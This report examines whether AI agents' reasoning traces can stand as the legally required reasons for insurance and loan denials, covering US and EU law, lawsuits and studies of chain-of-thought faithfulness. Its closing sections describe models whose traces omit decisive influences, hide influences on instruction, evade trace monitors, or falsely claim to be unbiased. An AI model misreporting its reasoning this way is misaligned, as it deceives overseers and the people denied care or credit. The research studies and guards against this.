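A trace could contain all of these items. It could also contain a guideline that the agent recalled from its training but the plan never adopted. If the plan copied that trace into a letter, it might tell a patient that it had relied on a rule it does not have. The plan therefore has to check each cited provision and guideline against its own documents. Software can do much of this by matching citations to documents.

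Under ERISA, a patient may also be able to get the trace itself. A patient who appeals can obtain all documents relevant to the claim, free of charge. The regulation's definition of relevant documents includes anything the plan generated while making the decision, even if the plan did not rely on it. On a plain reading, this covers a trace or trace summary that the plan has stored. The argument for access is simpler than under European data protection law, where the patient would have to argue about which sentences are personal data.

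In 2023, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Utah, Colorado and four other states, issued two rulings on what a denial letter must contain. Each concerned a teenager in residential mental health treatment whose plan had stopped or refused payment. In *D.K. v. United Behavioral Health*, the girl's doctors had advised that she needed long-term residential care. The court held that United could disagree with the doctors, but its letters had to address their opinions. It also rejected conclusions that the letters did not support with anything in her medical records.

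United argued that its reviewers' internal notes contained more of the reasoning. The court refused to count reasons that the family had not received during the appeal, because the process is meant to be a dialogue in which the family can answer the plan's actual points. It applied the same rule in *David P. v. United Healthcare*, where the plan had also failed to properly address the patient's substance abuse as a separate ground for treatment. Both decisions follow a wider rule against after-the-fact reasons, which kept United from relying on explanations that the family first received in litigation.

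A plan that keeps detailed traces but sends short letters would be in United's position. Even if the trace showed that the agent had considered every doctor's opinion, the court could refuse to take the trace into account because the patient had never seen it. The remedy can be expensive. In *D.K.*, the court upheld an order to pay the benefits outright, though in *David P.* it sent the claim back to United for a new decision.

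In these rulings, the courts tested what the letter contains. An agent could easily write a letter that names each treating doctor, summarises the doctor's view and cites the page of the record that contradicts it. That letter would avoid the defects the Tenth Circuit identified, even if the length of the stay or its cost had actually determined the outcome. A judge who read only the letter and the medical record could not detect the real reason.

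### Prior authorisation and denials that only clinicians may make

Insurers make many refusals before treatment, when a doctor asks for prior authorisation (approval in advance). Since 1 January 2026, a federal rule has required insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse such a request. The rule applies to Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that replace standard Medicare), Medicaid and children's health programmes, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, but it does not cover requests for drugs. The insurer must give the reason to the doctor or hospital that made the request, and they can usually spot more easily than a patient that an agent has misread a scan or overlooked an earlier treatment that failed.

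States have gone further and restricted who may refuse. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision. A tool that assists must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups.

Other states followed with different limits:

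| State | Rule | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Automated systems may not make an adverse medical decision, even in part | September 2025 |
| Maryland | AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity | January 2026 |
| Arizona | A medical director must personally review each denial on medical necessity | July 2026 |

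Texas's wording leaves the least room for an agent and Nebraska's leaves the most, since in Nebraska a clinician's brief agreement might count as a second basis for the decision. None of these laws covers every patient in its state, because ERISA generally exempts health plans from state insurance law when the employer pays the claims itself.

When a clinician must make the decision, the reasons for a denial have to be her own. An agent's trace records the agent's argument for a recommendation. A paragraph from the trace can fairly be given as her reason if she reads the file and forms her own view before adopting it. But if she approves a batch of recommendations without opening the files, the denial letter attributes to her a judgement she never made, even if the agent reasoned well.

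### The suits against UnitedHealth and Cigna

Two class actions test this kind of arrangement, though both concern older software rather than language models. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, elderly patients or their families are suing over nH Predict, a program that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth cut off payment according to these predictions and disciplined employees who departed from them. UnitedHealth has described the program as only a guide, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

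The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth rarely showed the program's reports to patients or doctors, and that its employees refused requests for them because the information was proprietary. They argue that patients therefore could not learn the actual basis for the refusal, and that most did not appeal. If that is true, UnitedHealth could have given a patient a medical reason for ending her cover when the decision was actually based on a predicted discharge date.

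The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, rests on the allegation that more than 90% of denials were reversed when patients challenged them. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. The complaint's estimate that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal comes from a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

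In February 2025, the judge dismissed four counts, including insurance bad faith and unfair insurance practices (Bloomberg Government, *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules*, 2025). The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims, and the plaintiffs say that software did. The case is therefore about who made the decisions. The allegation that patients never learned the real reasons may help to prove that software made the decisions, but it is not a separate legal claim.

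This focus limited what the plaintiffs could obtain. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. But it does not have to produce the program's data, rules or source code, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to the claim that UnitedHealth broke a promise about physicians.

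On 1 September, the judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September, contains no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns PxDx, a process that compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used it to reject more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm. It also argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its plans required, because they used the process.

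Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a plan that promises a decision by a medical director does not permit an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation of an older California law that allows only licensed professionals to make such denials. He was ruling on whether the allegations, if true, would be unlawful, so Cigna can still contest all of them at trial, including the 1.2 seconds.

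The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose that PxDx was the reason for a denial. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. Three plaintiffs had no such letter on file and offered no evidence that Cigna had used PxDx without sending one. The judge concluded that Cigna had not used PxDx to review their claims, so they lost their right to challenge the process.

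When an insurer conceals automation, patients will struggle to prove it. The missing disclosure counts as evidence that no automation took place, and the records that could prove otherwise belong to the insurer. A log of every use of an agent would help patients even if nobody trusted the agent's reasoning trace.

Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to proceed as a class action and January 2027 for Cigna's response. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. A parallel suit over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

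### What insurance supervisors expect

Supervisors can demand information that a policyholder cannot. The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023 and since issued in some form by about half the states, covers every stage of insurance from marketing to claims. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, test them for errors and unfair discrimination, and document this work. The bulletin also states that decisions made with AI remain subject to the unfair claims practices act. An agent's denial therefore needs the same reasonable and accurate explanation as an employee's.

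In 2026 the NAIC piloted an evaluation tool with twelve states. The tool is a set of questionnaires that examiners can send to an insurer about how widely it uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems are high-risk and what data they use. An examiner could use the answers to identify an AI agent that refuses claims, then ask how the insurer knows that its denial letters are accurate. The tool does not specify a test for that accuracy.

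The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance for national supervisors in August 2025. It focuses on uses that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk. The Act classifies pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance as high-risk, and the right to an explanation in Article 86 is relevant to those uses. The opinion therefore matters most for areas such as car insurance and ordinary claims handling.

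EIOPA wants insurers to be able to explain an AI system's outcomes meaningfully, with the detail adapted to the reader. A supervisor may need to know how the model works overall, while a customer needs a simple explanation of her own case. For models that are hard to interpret, EIOPA's opinion mentions attribution methods such as SHAP, along with safeguards such as closer human oversight. Attribution methods suit a pricing model with a fixed list of inputs. For an agent that has read a policy, a plumber's report and a claims history, an insurer would have to rely more on the safeguards and on checking each cited clause and fact against the documents.

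## Does the law ask for the real cause of a decision or a sound justification?

A firm can give true and sensible reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. Whether they satisfy a duty to give reasons depends on how a court reads the duty. On a causal reading, the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision. On a justificatory reading, they must be true, relevant and sufficient grounds that the decision-maker endorses, even if something else produced the decision. People often read court judgments in the justificatory way, caring much more about whether the argument holds than about what first inclined the judge towards it.

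If the language errors in the letter changed the outcome in the loan case, a notice that lists only debt and time in the job as reasons fails under the causal reading. It seems to pass under the justificatory reading, since both facts are true and many lenders would worry about them.

However, the grounds must also be sufficient. In the earlier counterfactual test, the agent approved the applicant in 60 out of 100 runs after the letter was corrected, even though the debt and job stayed the same. The lender can hardly call the debt and job sufficient grounds for refusal if its system usually approves an applicant with both. Even on the justificatory reading, the lender has to compare its stated grounds with the applications it approves, which it cannot do from the trace of a single refusal.

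### Where the wording of each law points

US credit law is the closest to the causal reading, because Regulation B requires reasons that describe the factors "actually considered or scored". Under the instructions for its sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would include references it did not use.

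An agent considers debt before almost any refusal, so a lender could say that debt was "actually considered" even when the letter made the difference. The duty to give the principal reasons mostly prevents this, since a factor that made no difference is hard to describe as a principal reason. But the causal requirement applies only to the factors, not to the lender's argument about them.

In Europe, the CJEU's phrase "actually applied" also suggests that the law asks for the real cause, though the phrase refers to a procedure and principles, not to factors. A lender could summarise the lending policy it gave the agent and say that the policy contains its principles. That would tell the applicant what the lender instructed the agent to do, which may differ from what the agent did. The phrase "main elements of the decision taken" in Article 86 of the AI Act could mean either the real cause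 or a sound justification.

Insurance law treats cover and claims differently. For cover, the model law on credit information uses the causal phrase "primarily influenced", although standard phrases from credit bureaus can satisfy that requirement. Claims law comes closest to requiring only a sound justification, because a valid exclusion usually defeats a claim regardless of what led the insurer to it. The ERISA rulings, which tested what the denial letters contained, also fit this reading. However, the word "accurate" in the model claims act supports the causal reading, as does California's requirement that insurers name the basis they relied on.

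### Underwriters also misreport their reasons

The best argument for accepting traces is that the law already accepts reasons from people who cannot reliably tell what caused their decisions. For example, an underwriter refuses a loan and writes "excessive obligations" in the file, and the lender copies the phrase into the notice. Nobody tests whether the applicant's name or spelling influenced the decision. It would be odd to reject an equally sensible account because software wrote it.

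Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people's explanations of their own choices can be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" before answering questions such as naming a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never attributed their answers to the word pairs, and instead said, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked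 the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly have caused them. So their explanations are right when the real influence was conspicuous and plausible, and wrong when it was neither. By this account, an underwriter who refuses an applicant because of enormous debts will report the reason correctly. An underwriter put off by the grammar of the applicant's letter will probably blame the debts too, as the loan agent may have done.

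The two psychologists admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they often mispredicted what would influence people. The stocking experiment remains disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment does not show introspection to be untrustworthy, because sceptics are mistaken about what people introspect on.

In a later experiment, individuals explained choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% including those they reported later.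 Their explanations of the swapped choices were as confident and detailed as their explanations of real ones. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. The finding may apply less to underwriters, whose decisions have consequences and who have a file to consult.

Jury selection is closer to lending, because the law can require a reason and forbids a particular reason. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), US prosecutors may not remove potential jurors because of their race. In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Sommers and Norton (2007) asked participants to choose which of two potential jurors to remove. A juror's race affected the choice, yet 96% of participants gave as their main reason either one juror's familiarity with police misconduct or the other's scepticism about statistics, according to *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*. The experiment cannot distinguish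 participants who did not know that race had influenced them from those who hid it.

Writing a trace before the decision may not make it much better than these explanations, though a lender might argue that it does. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) found that people came up with justifications for biased choices while they were still evaluating the candidates, as well as afterwards.

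Newer evidence gives more reason to trust underwriters' accounts of their decisions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. On average, a person's reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, described that person's weights less accurately than the person did, which suggests that people know something about their decisions that an outsider cannot infer.

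Choosing a home by size, kitchen and traffic resembles underwriting more than choosing between identical stockings does. But the researchers supplied the list of attributes, so neither the reports nor the estimated weights would have shown an influence outside it, such as a home's position on the screen. Similarly, an underwriter may be good at ranking debt against time in the job and still not notice that the letter mattered.

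### What an agent changes

Underwriters differ from agents in that a lawyer can question them under oath, which deters lies but does little about honest mistakes. The shoppers who denied that position mattered would presumably have said the same under oath. A more important difference is that an underwriter puts her name to a reason and can lose her job if it is false, whereas no one can hold an agent responsible in this way. A lender can partly make up for this by making an employee responsible for each reason. In a federal lawsuit, the applicant can also require the lender to provide a witness to testify on its behalf, and can ask that witness how the lender checked its agent's reasons.

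The law may have tolerated untested explanations from underwriters partly because no one could test them. That reason doesn't apply to a lender that uses an agent, because the lender can rerun the agent's decisions thousands of times and learn how often the stated reasons are wrong.

But the law should not treat an agent more harshly just because its mistakes are visible. A lender that has measured a 3% error rate in its notices knows more about their accuracy than one whose fifty underwriters have an unknown error rate. Being able to rerun an agent's decisions is a good reason to require tests, but not to prefer people who have not been tested.

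Agents also differ from human underwriters in scale. If one agent refuses 20,000 applicants a year and its trace omits the decisive factor in 5% of cases, the lender would send 1,000 inaccurate notices, many with the same omission. Fifty underwriters would also make mistakes, but their mistakes would vary, and an applicant refused over her spelling at one branch might be approved at another. If several lenders use the same model, she may be refused for the same undisclosed reason at each of them.

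Repetition also makes the error easier to prove. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion, largely because individual managers had used their own discretion. Applicants whom the same agent rejected under the same instructions could much more easily show that their cases raise a common question.

### Is an agent a scoring system or a judgmental one?

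Regulation B was written for points scorecards and human underwriters, and an agent resembles both. The CFPB's text defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction". To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must also meet four criteria:

- It rests on data that compare creditworthy with non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
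- Its developer built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
- Its developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when necessary.

Under Regulation B, a judgmental system is any system for evaluating credit applicants that does not qualify as an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a page for bank compliance staff, explains that lenders may lawfully automate decisions with a judgmental system.

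The argument for calling an agent a scoring system starts with the word "mechanically". The agent is software, the lender gives it the same instructions for every applicant, and no employee weighs the facts. It is still a machine even if chance makes its answers vary between runs.

The definitions favor calling it judgmental. An agent that reads a covering letter and decides what else to look up does not work from a fixed set of key attributes. More importantly, a general-purpose language model learned from text, not from a comparison of good and bad borrowers, so it fails the first criterion. If a lender trained a model on its own loan results and validated it, that model might qualify. The lender would have to keep revalidating it on its own data, presumably also whenever the provider released a new version.

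The applicant's lawyer can still argue that the scoring rules apply. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* explains that the four criteria exist to determine which systems may use age as a predictive factor. The commentary on reasons refers to "a credit scoring system", without the longer label. A mechanical system that fails the criteria could therefore count as judgmental for questions about age but as a scoring system for the notice. On any reading, an agent is subject to at least one of the two sets of rules, because the Federal Reserve's copy of the commentary applies the Act and the regulation to all methods of credit evaluation.

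The classification affects several things the lender must do.

| Question | Scoring system | Judgmental system |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors may the notice name? | Those the system actually scored | Those in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed |
| Does the commentary separately forbid leaving out a principal factor? | Yes | No, but the general duty to give principal reasons applies |
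| How must the lender select the reasons? | By comparing scores with a benchmark, or by a method with substantially similar results | The commentary names no method |
| May the system use age? | Yes, if it meets the four criteria and does not count old age against people | Only to assess a "pertinent element of creditworthiness" |

Under the scoring rules, the lender in the loan case would have to rerun the agent many times to make up for the missing factor scores. If the reruns showed that the letter was a principal reason for the decision, the lender would have to name it. Under the judgmental rules, the lender could start from the trace as it would from an underwriter's notes. This makes a trace look more acceptable, but the lender would still need to find out whether the decision would have been different without the letter.

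The judgmental rule also depends on who counts as "the person making the decision." A better answer than the clerk who signs off is the lender itself, because the regulation defines "person" to include a corporation. On that reading, the lender reviewed whatever its agent read on its behalf. If the person were instead a clerk who read only a trace summary, the lender could argue that she never reviewed the letter, so the notice need not mention it. The lender would then have less to disclose if the clerk read less.

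Age is a less obvious problem. An agent may find a date of birth on an identity document that the lender collected for another purpose. If the agent counts as a judgmental system, it may use the applicant's age only to assess something with a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness, such as how long her income is likely to last. It may not rely on a vague sense that older borrowers are risky. The CFPB's commentary describes scoring systems as generally objective and warns that unequal treatment can enter through individual discretion. An agent can introduce the same kind of discretion even when no person is involved in the decision.

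### How courts treat reasons they doubt

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not defend an order on grounds it had not originally relied on. Managers had bought shares in their own company while it was being reorganised, and the Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other holders. It justified the refusal with rules it believed courts had laid down, but the Supreme Court held that those rules did not support the order. The Commission then reached the same result with reasons of its own, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

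*Chenery* is about when an agency gives its reasons and who gives them. It does not require a court to find out what the officials were thinking, and in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the Court had already disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he reached a decision. If a public agency used the loan agent, a fluent but unfaithful rationale issued with the refusal would probably pass. A better rationale that the model wrote for the agency's lawyers a year later would fail, even if it was faithful. *Chenery* does not bind private lenders, though the rule against after-the-fact reasons in the ERISA rulings has a similar effect on health plans.

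In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court came closer to requiring the real cause. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court accepted that the evidence could support adding the question, but sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed contrived. It wrote that the law requires agencies to offer "genuine justifications".

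The view that the law asks only for a sound justification cannot explain that result, because the Court found the decision itself defensible. But the judgment is narrow. The Court said that an agency's stated reason does not fail merely because the agency also had unstated ones, and challengers normally need a strong showing of bad faith before they can look behind the official record. When a trace is unfaithful, the stated reason differs from the real one without anyone having arranged it. If nobody acted in bad faith, the person refused may never obtain the evidence of the mismatch. But if an agency has run a counterfactual test, learned that the letters matter, and gone on issuing the same two reasons, those reasons could fairly be called "contrived".

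Discrimination law applies to private firms. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a rejected job applicant first presents facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then state a legitimate reason for the rejection. The applicant can try to show that this reason is a pretext, for example by showing that the employer hired others to whom it applied equally. Many federal courts use the same steps in credit discrimination cases, although the Seventh Circuit appeals court has declined to.

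In the loan case, the applicant could point to approved borrowers with the same debt and equally new jobs. She could also use reruns to apply the counterfactual test, which *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) described as the usual test of causation: changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Correcting her grammar shows that the letter mattered, but a different outcome after changing only her apparent national origin would be better evidence that the agent treated her differently because of her origin.

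An employee who proves that the employer's stated reason was false may still lose a discrimination case. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the employer's reasons for dismissing a Black supervisor but was not persuaded that the real reason was race. The Supreme Court held that the supervisor was not automatically entitled to win. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), a jury may, but does not have to, infer discrimination from a false reason.

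Several appeals courts also excuse an employer that honestly believed its stated reason, even if it was mistaken. A lender that trusted a fluent trace would try this defence, but it fits badly. The rule usually protects a mistake about the other person, such as a sincere but wrong belief that an employee stole, whereas the lender would be mistaken about why its own system refused the applicant. Honest belief also would not make an inaccurate adverse action notice accurate. To challenge the notice under Regulation B, the applicant would need to show that the language errors were a principal reason for the refusal and that the lender left them out. She would not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

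## Do reasoning traces show what produced a model's answer?

The lender in the loan case can write an accurate notice only if it knows whether the covering letter was a principal reason for the refusal. The agent's trace does not list the letter. How far the lender can rely on that omission depends on how often models leave out things that influenced them. Researchers have measured this since 2023, mostly with quiz questions, where they control what goes into the prompt. Some found that traces usually omit an influence, and others found that omissions are extremely rare. The findings differ largely because some tests required the model to write something down to use the information and others did not.

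Many researchers have assumed that traces show how a model reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built traces into their models or datasets also treated the traces as a way to interpret the model.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the answers. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or code that appears to mark A as correct. Comparing the two answers is the same counterfactual test used in the loan case. If the model chooses C without the hint and A with it, the hint probably changed the answer, and the researchers then check whether the trace mentions the hint.

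Turpin and colleagues made the approach well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was A, which drew the models towards A on the next question. The planted feature affected the answers, but none of the written reasoning mentioned it, according to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist.

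In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic ran the test with six kinds of hint on newer models, which write long traces before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. For many combinations of model and hint, the rate was between 1% and 20%, a range that *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) quotes from the paper.

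These percentages cover only the answers that a hint changed. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with hints, the hints change 200 answers, and 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint. The rate is 25%, and it doesn't measure anything about the other 800 traces.

A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, a researcher might have credited the hints with all 16 changes and faulted the traces for not mentioning them. Anthropic's 2025 paper corrects for guessing, though METR doubts that the correction covers every case.

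The wording of the hint matters as well. In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged hints that appealed to someone's opinion in 60% of cases but never acknowledged the marking code. METR found that such differences depended on small details of presentation.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across many components, so any readable account has to leave something out. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests.

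The distinction is reasonable, but it would not help a lender much. If the omitted influence changed the outcome, it was probably a principal reason, and Regulation B does not allow a lender to leave one out.

### Cutting or corrupting the trace

The model's answer may also be effectively fixed before it writes the trace. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning. To detect it, researchers cut the trace short, reword it or insert a mistake, and then have the model continue to an answer. In the loan case, they might change the debt ratio in the trace from 41% to 14%. If the agent relies on the trace, it should then refuse the loan less often.

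Lanham and colleagues introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They found that models relied on their traces much more for some tasks than for others, and that more capable models often relied on them less. However, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which repeated the measurement on other models, reports that a mid-sized model in the original experiment relied on its trace more than smaller and larger ones did.

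When a model's answer depends little on its trace, the task may simply have been easy for the model, just as an experienced underwriter might reach the same decision without taking notes. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models strongly favoured an answer from the start, they mostly gave it with or without a trace. Unfaithful traces were more common when the initial preference was weak. A lender therefore cannot treat an unchanged answer as proof that the trace is false.

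The effect of changing a step also depends on where it falls in the trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes an experiment in which corrupting a step stopped having any effect about 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. The last lines of a trace may therefore influence the decision least, even though they often state the grounds most neatly and are probably the lines a lender would choose to quote.

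If altering a passage in the trace changes the answer, the model used that passage, but it may have used other things too. The loan agent could respond correctly to a changed debt ratio and still refuse people because of their letters. If the answer stays the same, the agent may have corrected the error using the figure in the application.

Most lenders could not run this test anyway, because they hold the reasoning only in encrypted form and cannot edit it.

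### Asking the question in reverse

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without hints or edited traces, which are artificial. It used 4,834 pairs of factual questions in which the second reverses the first, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", so a model that answers no to both contradicts itself.

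For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning correctly placed them in different hemispheres. When the researchers asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, the correct answer was yes, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example they show, its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks sensible alone, so a reader would have to compare them to notice the inconsistency.

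The researchers had 15 models answer each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if three things were true:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model leaned towards yes, or towards no, across all questions of that type.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

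GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5%. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance had 0.04%, or two pairs. The researchers could not rule out that rewording a question made the models recall different facts. But in a typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved different arguments from the same facts. The lean towards yes or no was also partly detectable inside the models before they started writing.

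Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly in Anthropic's test and almost perfectly in this one. The results are compatible because Anthropic counted how often the reasoning omitted a hint that had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions across all pairs of questions, most of which contained nothing to mislead the model.

A lender could adapt the reversed question by asking its agent which of two applicants is the worse risk, then asking again with their order swapped. This would expose an agent that favours whichever applicant comes first, but not one that always marks people down for language errors, because that agent would choose the same applicant both times. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect on questions of judgement, where several answers are defensible.

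### Details mentioned in passing

Loan applications contain many incidental details but rarely anything like a hint from a Stanford professor. An experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) comes closer to these conditions. It covered seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. These are older than the models a lender would rent today, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

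In one task, a user chooses between two flights and mentions in passing that one airline has been criticised for its labour practices. Such details changed between 31% and 53% of the choices, depending on the model. A second language model, the monitor, then read each trace and judged whether the detail had influenced the choice. This was easy because the monitor's prompt identified the detail to look for. In a comparison version, the user explicitly told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so.

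The table shows how often the monitor found the influence when the detail had shifted the model's answer or rating.

| Task | Model told to use the detail and hide it | Detail mentioned in passing | Mentioned in passing, with an instruction to set such details aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
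| Hard quiz questions, with a pattern in the earlier answers | 60% | 5% on average in six models, 75% in the seventh | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The models were poor at hiding an influence when instructed to, because they tended to write about the instruction. Without that instruction, the influence was often much harder to find, except in the software task, where the models almost always discussed the detail.

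The last column should worry lenders most. A careful lender might well tell its agent to assess only the applicant's finances and ignore how the letter is written. In the everyday choices, a similar instruction barely reduced the number of changed answers but removed most of the evidence from the traces. Part of this loss of evidence came from traces that discussed the detail and then dismissed it. An employee who read "the letter contains errors, but these are not relevant" would naturally believe the errors had not mattered.

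Models can give false assurances of this kind even without such an instruction. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical estimates and found that the models' own preferences influenced the figures. Qwen models explained this influence in their traces, while Claude models falsely claimed to be unbiased. In mathematics, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example and then claimed a "careful examination" that it had not written out.

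Faithfulness rates also differ widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites tests by Young (2026) of 12 openly available models, whose rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. So a lender cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another, or to the next version of the same one.

### When a model has to write out its steps

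One argument for relying on traces is that models need them to solve long problems. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. But it can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR compares the trace to a scratchpad and argues that it should be most informative when the model cannot do the task without one.

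To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some contained the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR checked which clues each of three models could solve when the model had to answer immediately. It then attached the clues to mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve, with a prompt that pushed the models to use the clues.

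In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the models to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the trace plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue. Professional testers spent 119 hours writing prompts to make the models hide their reasoning, but could not change this result for these complex clues.

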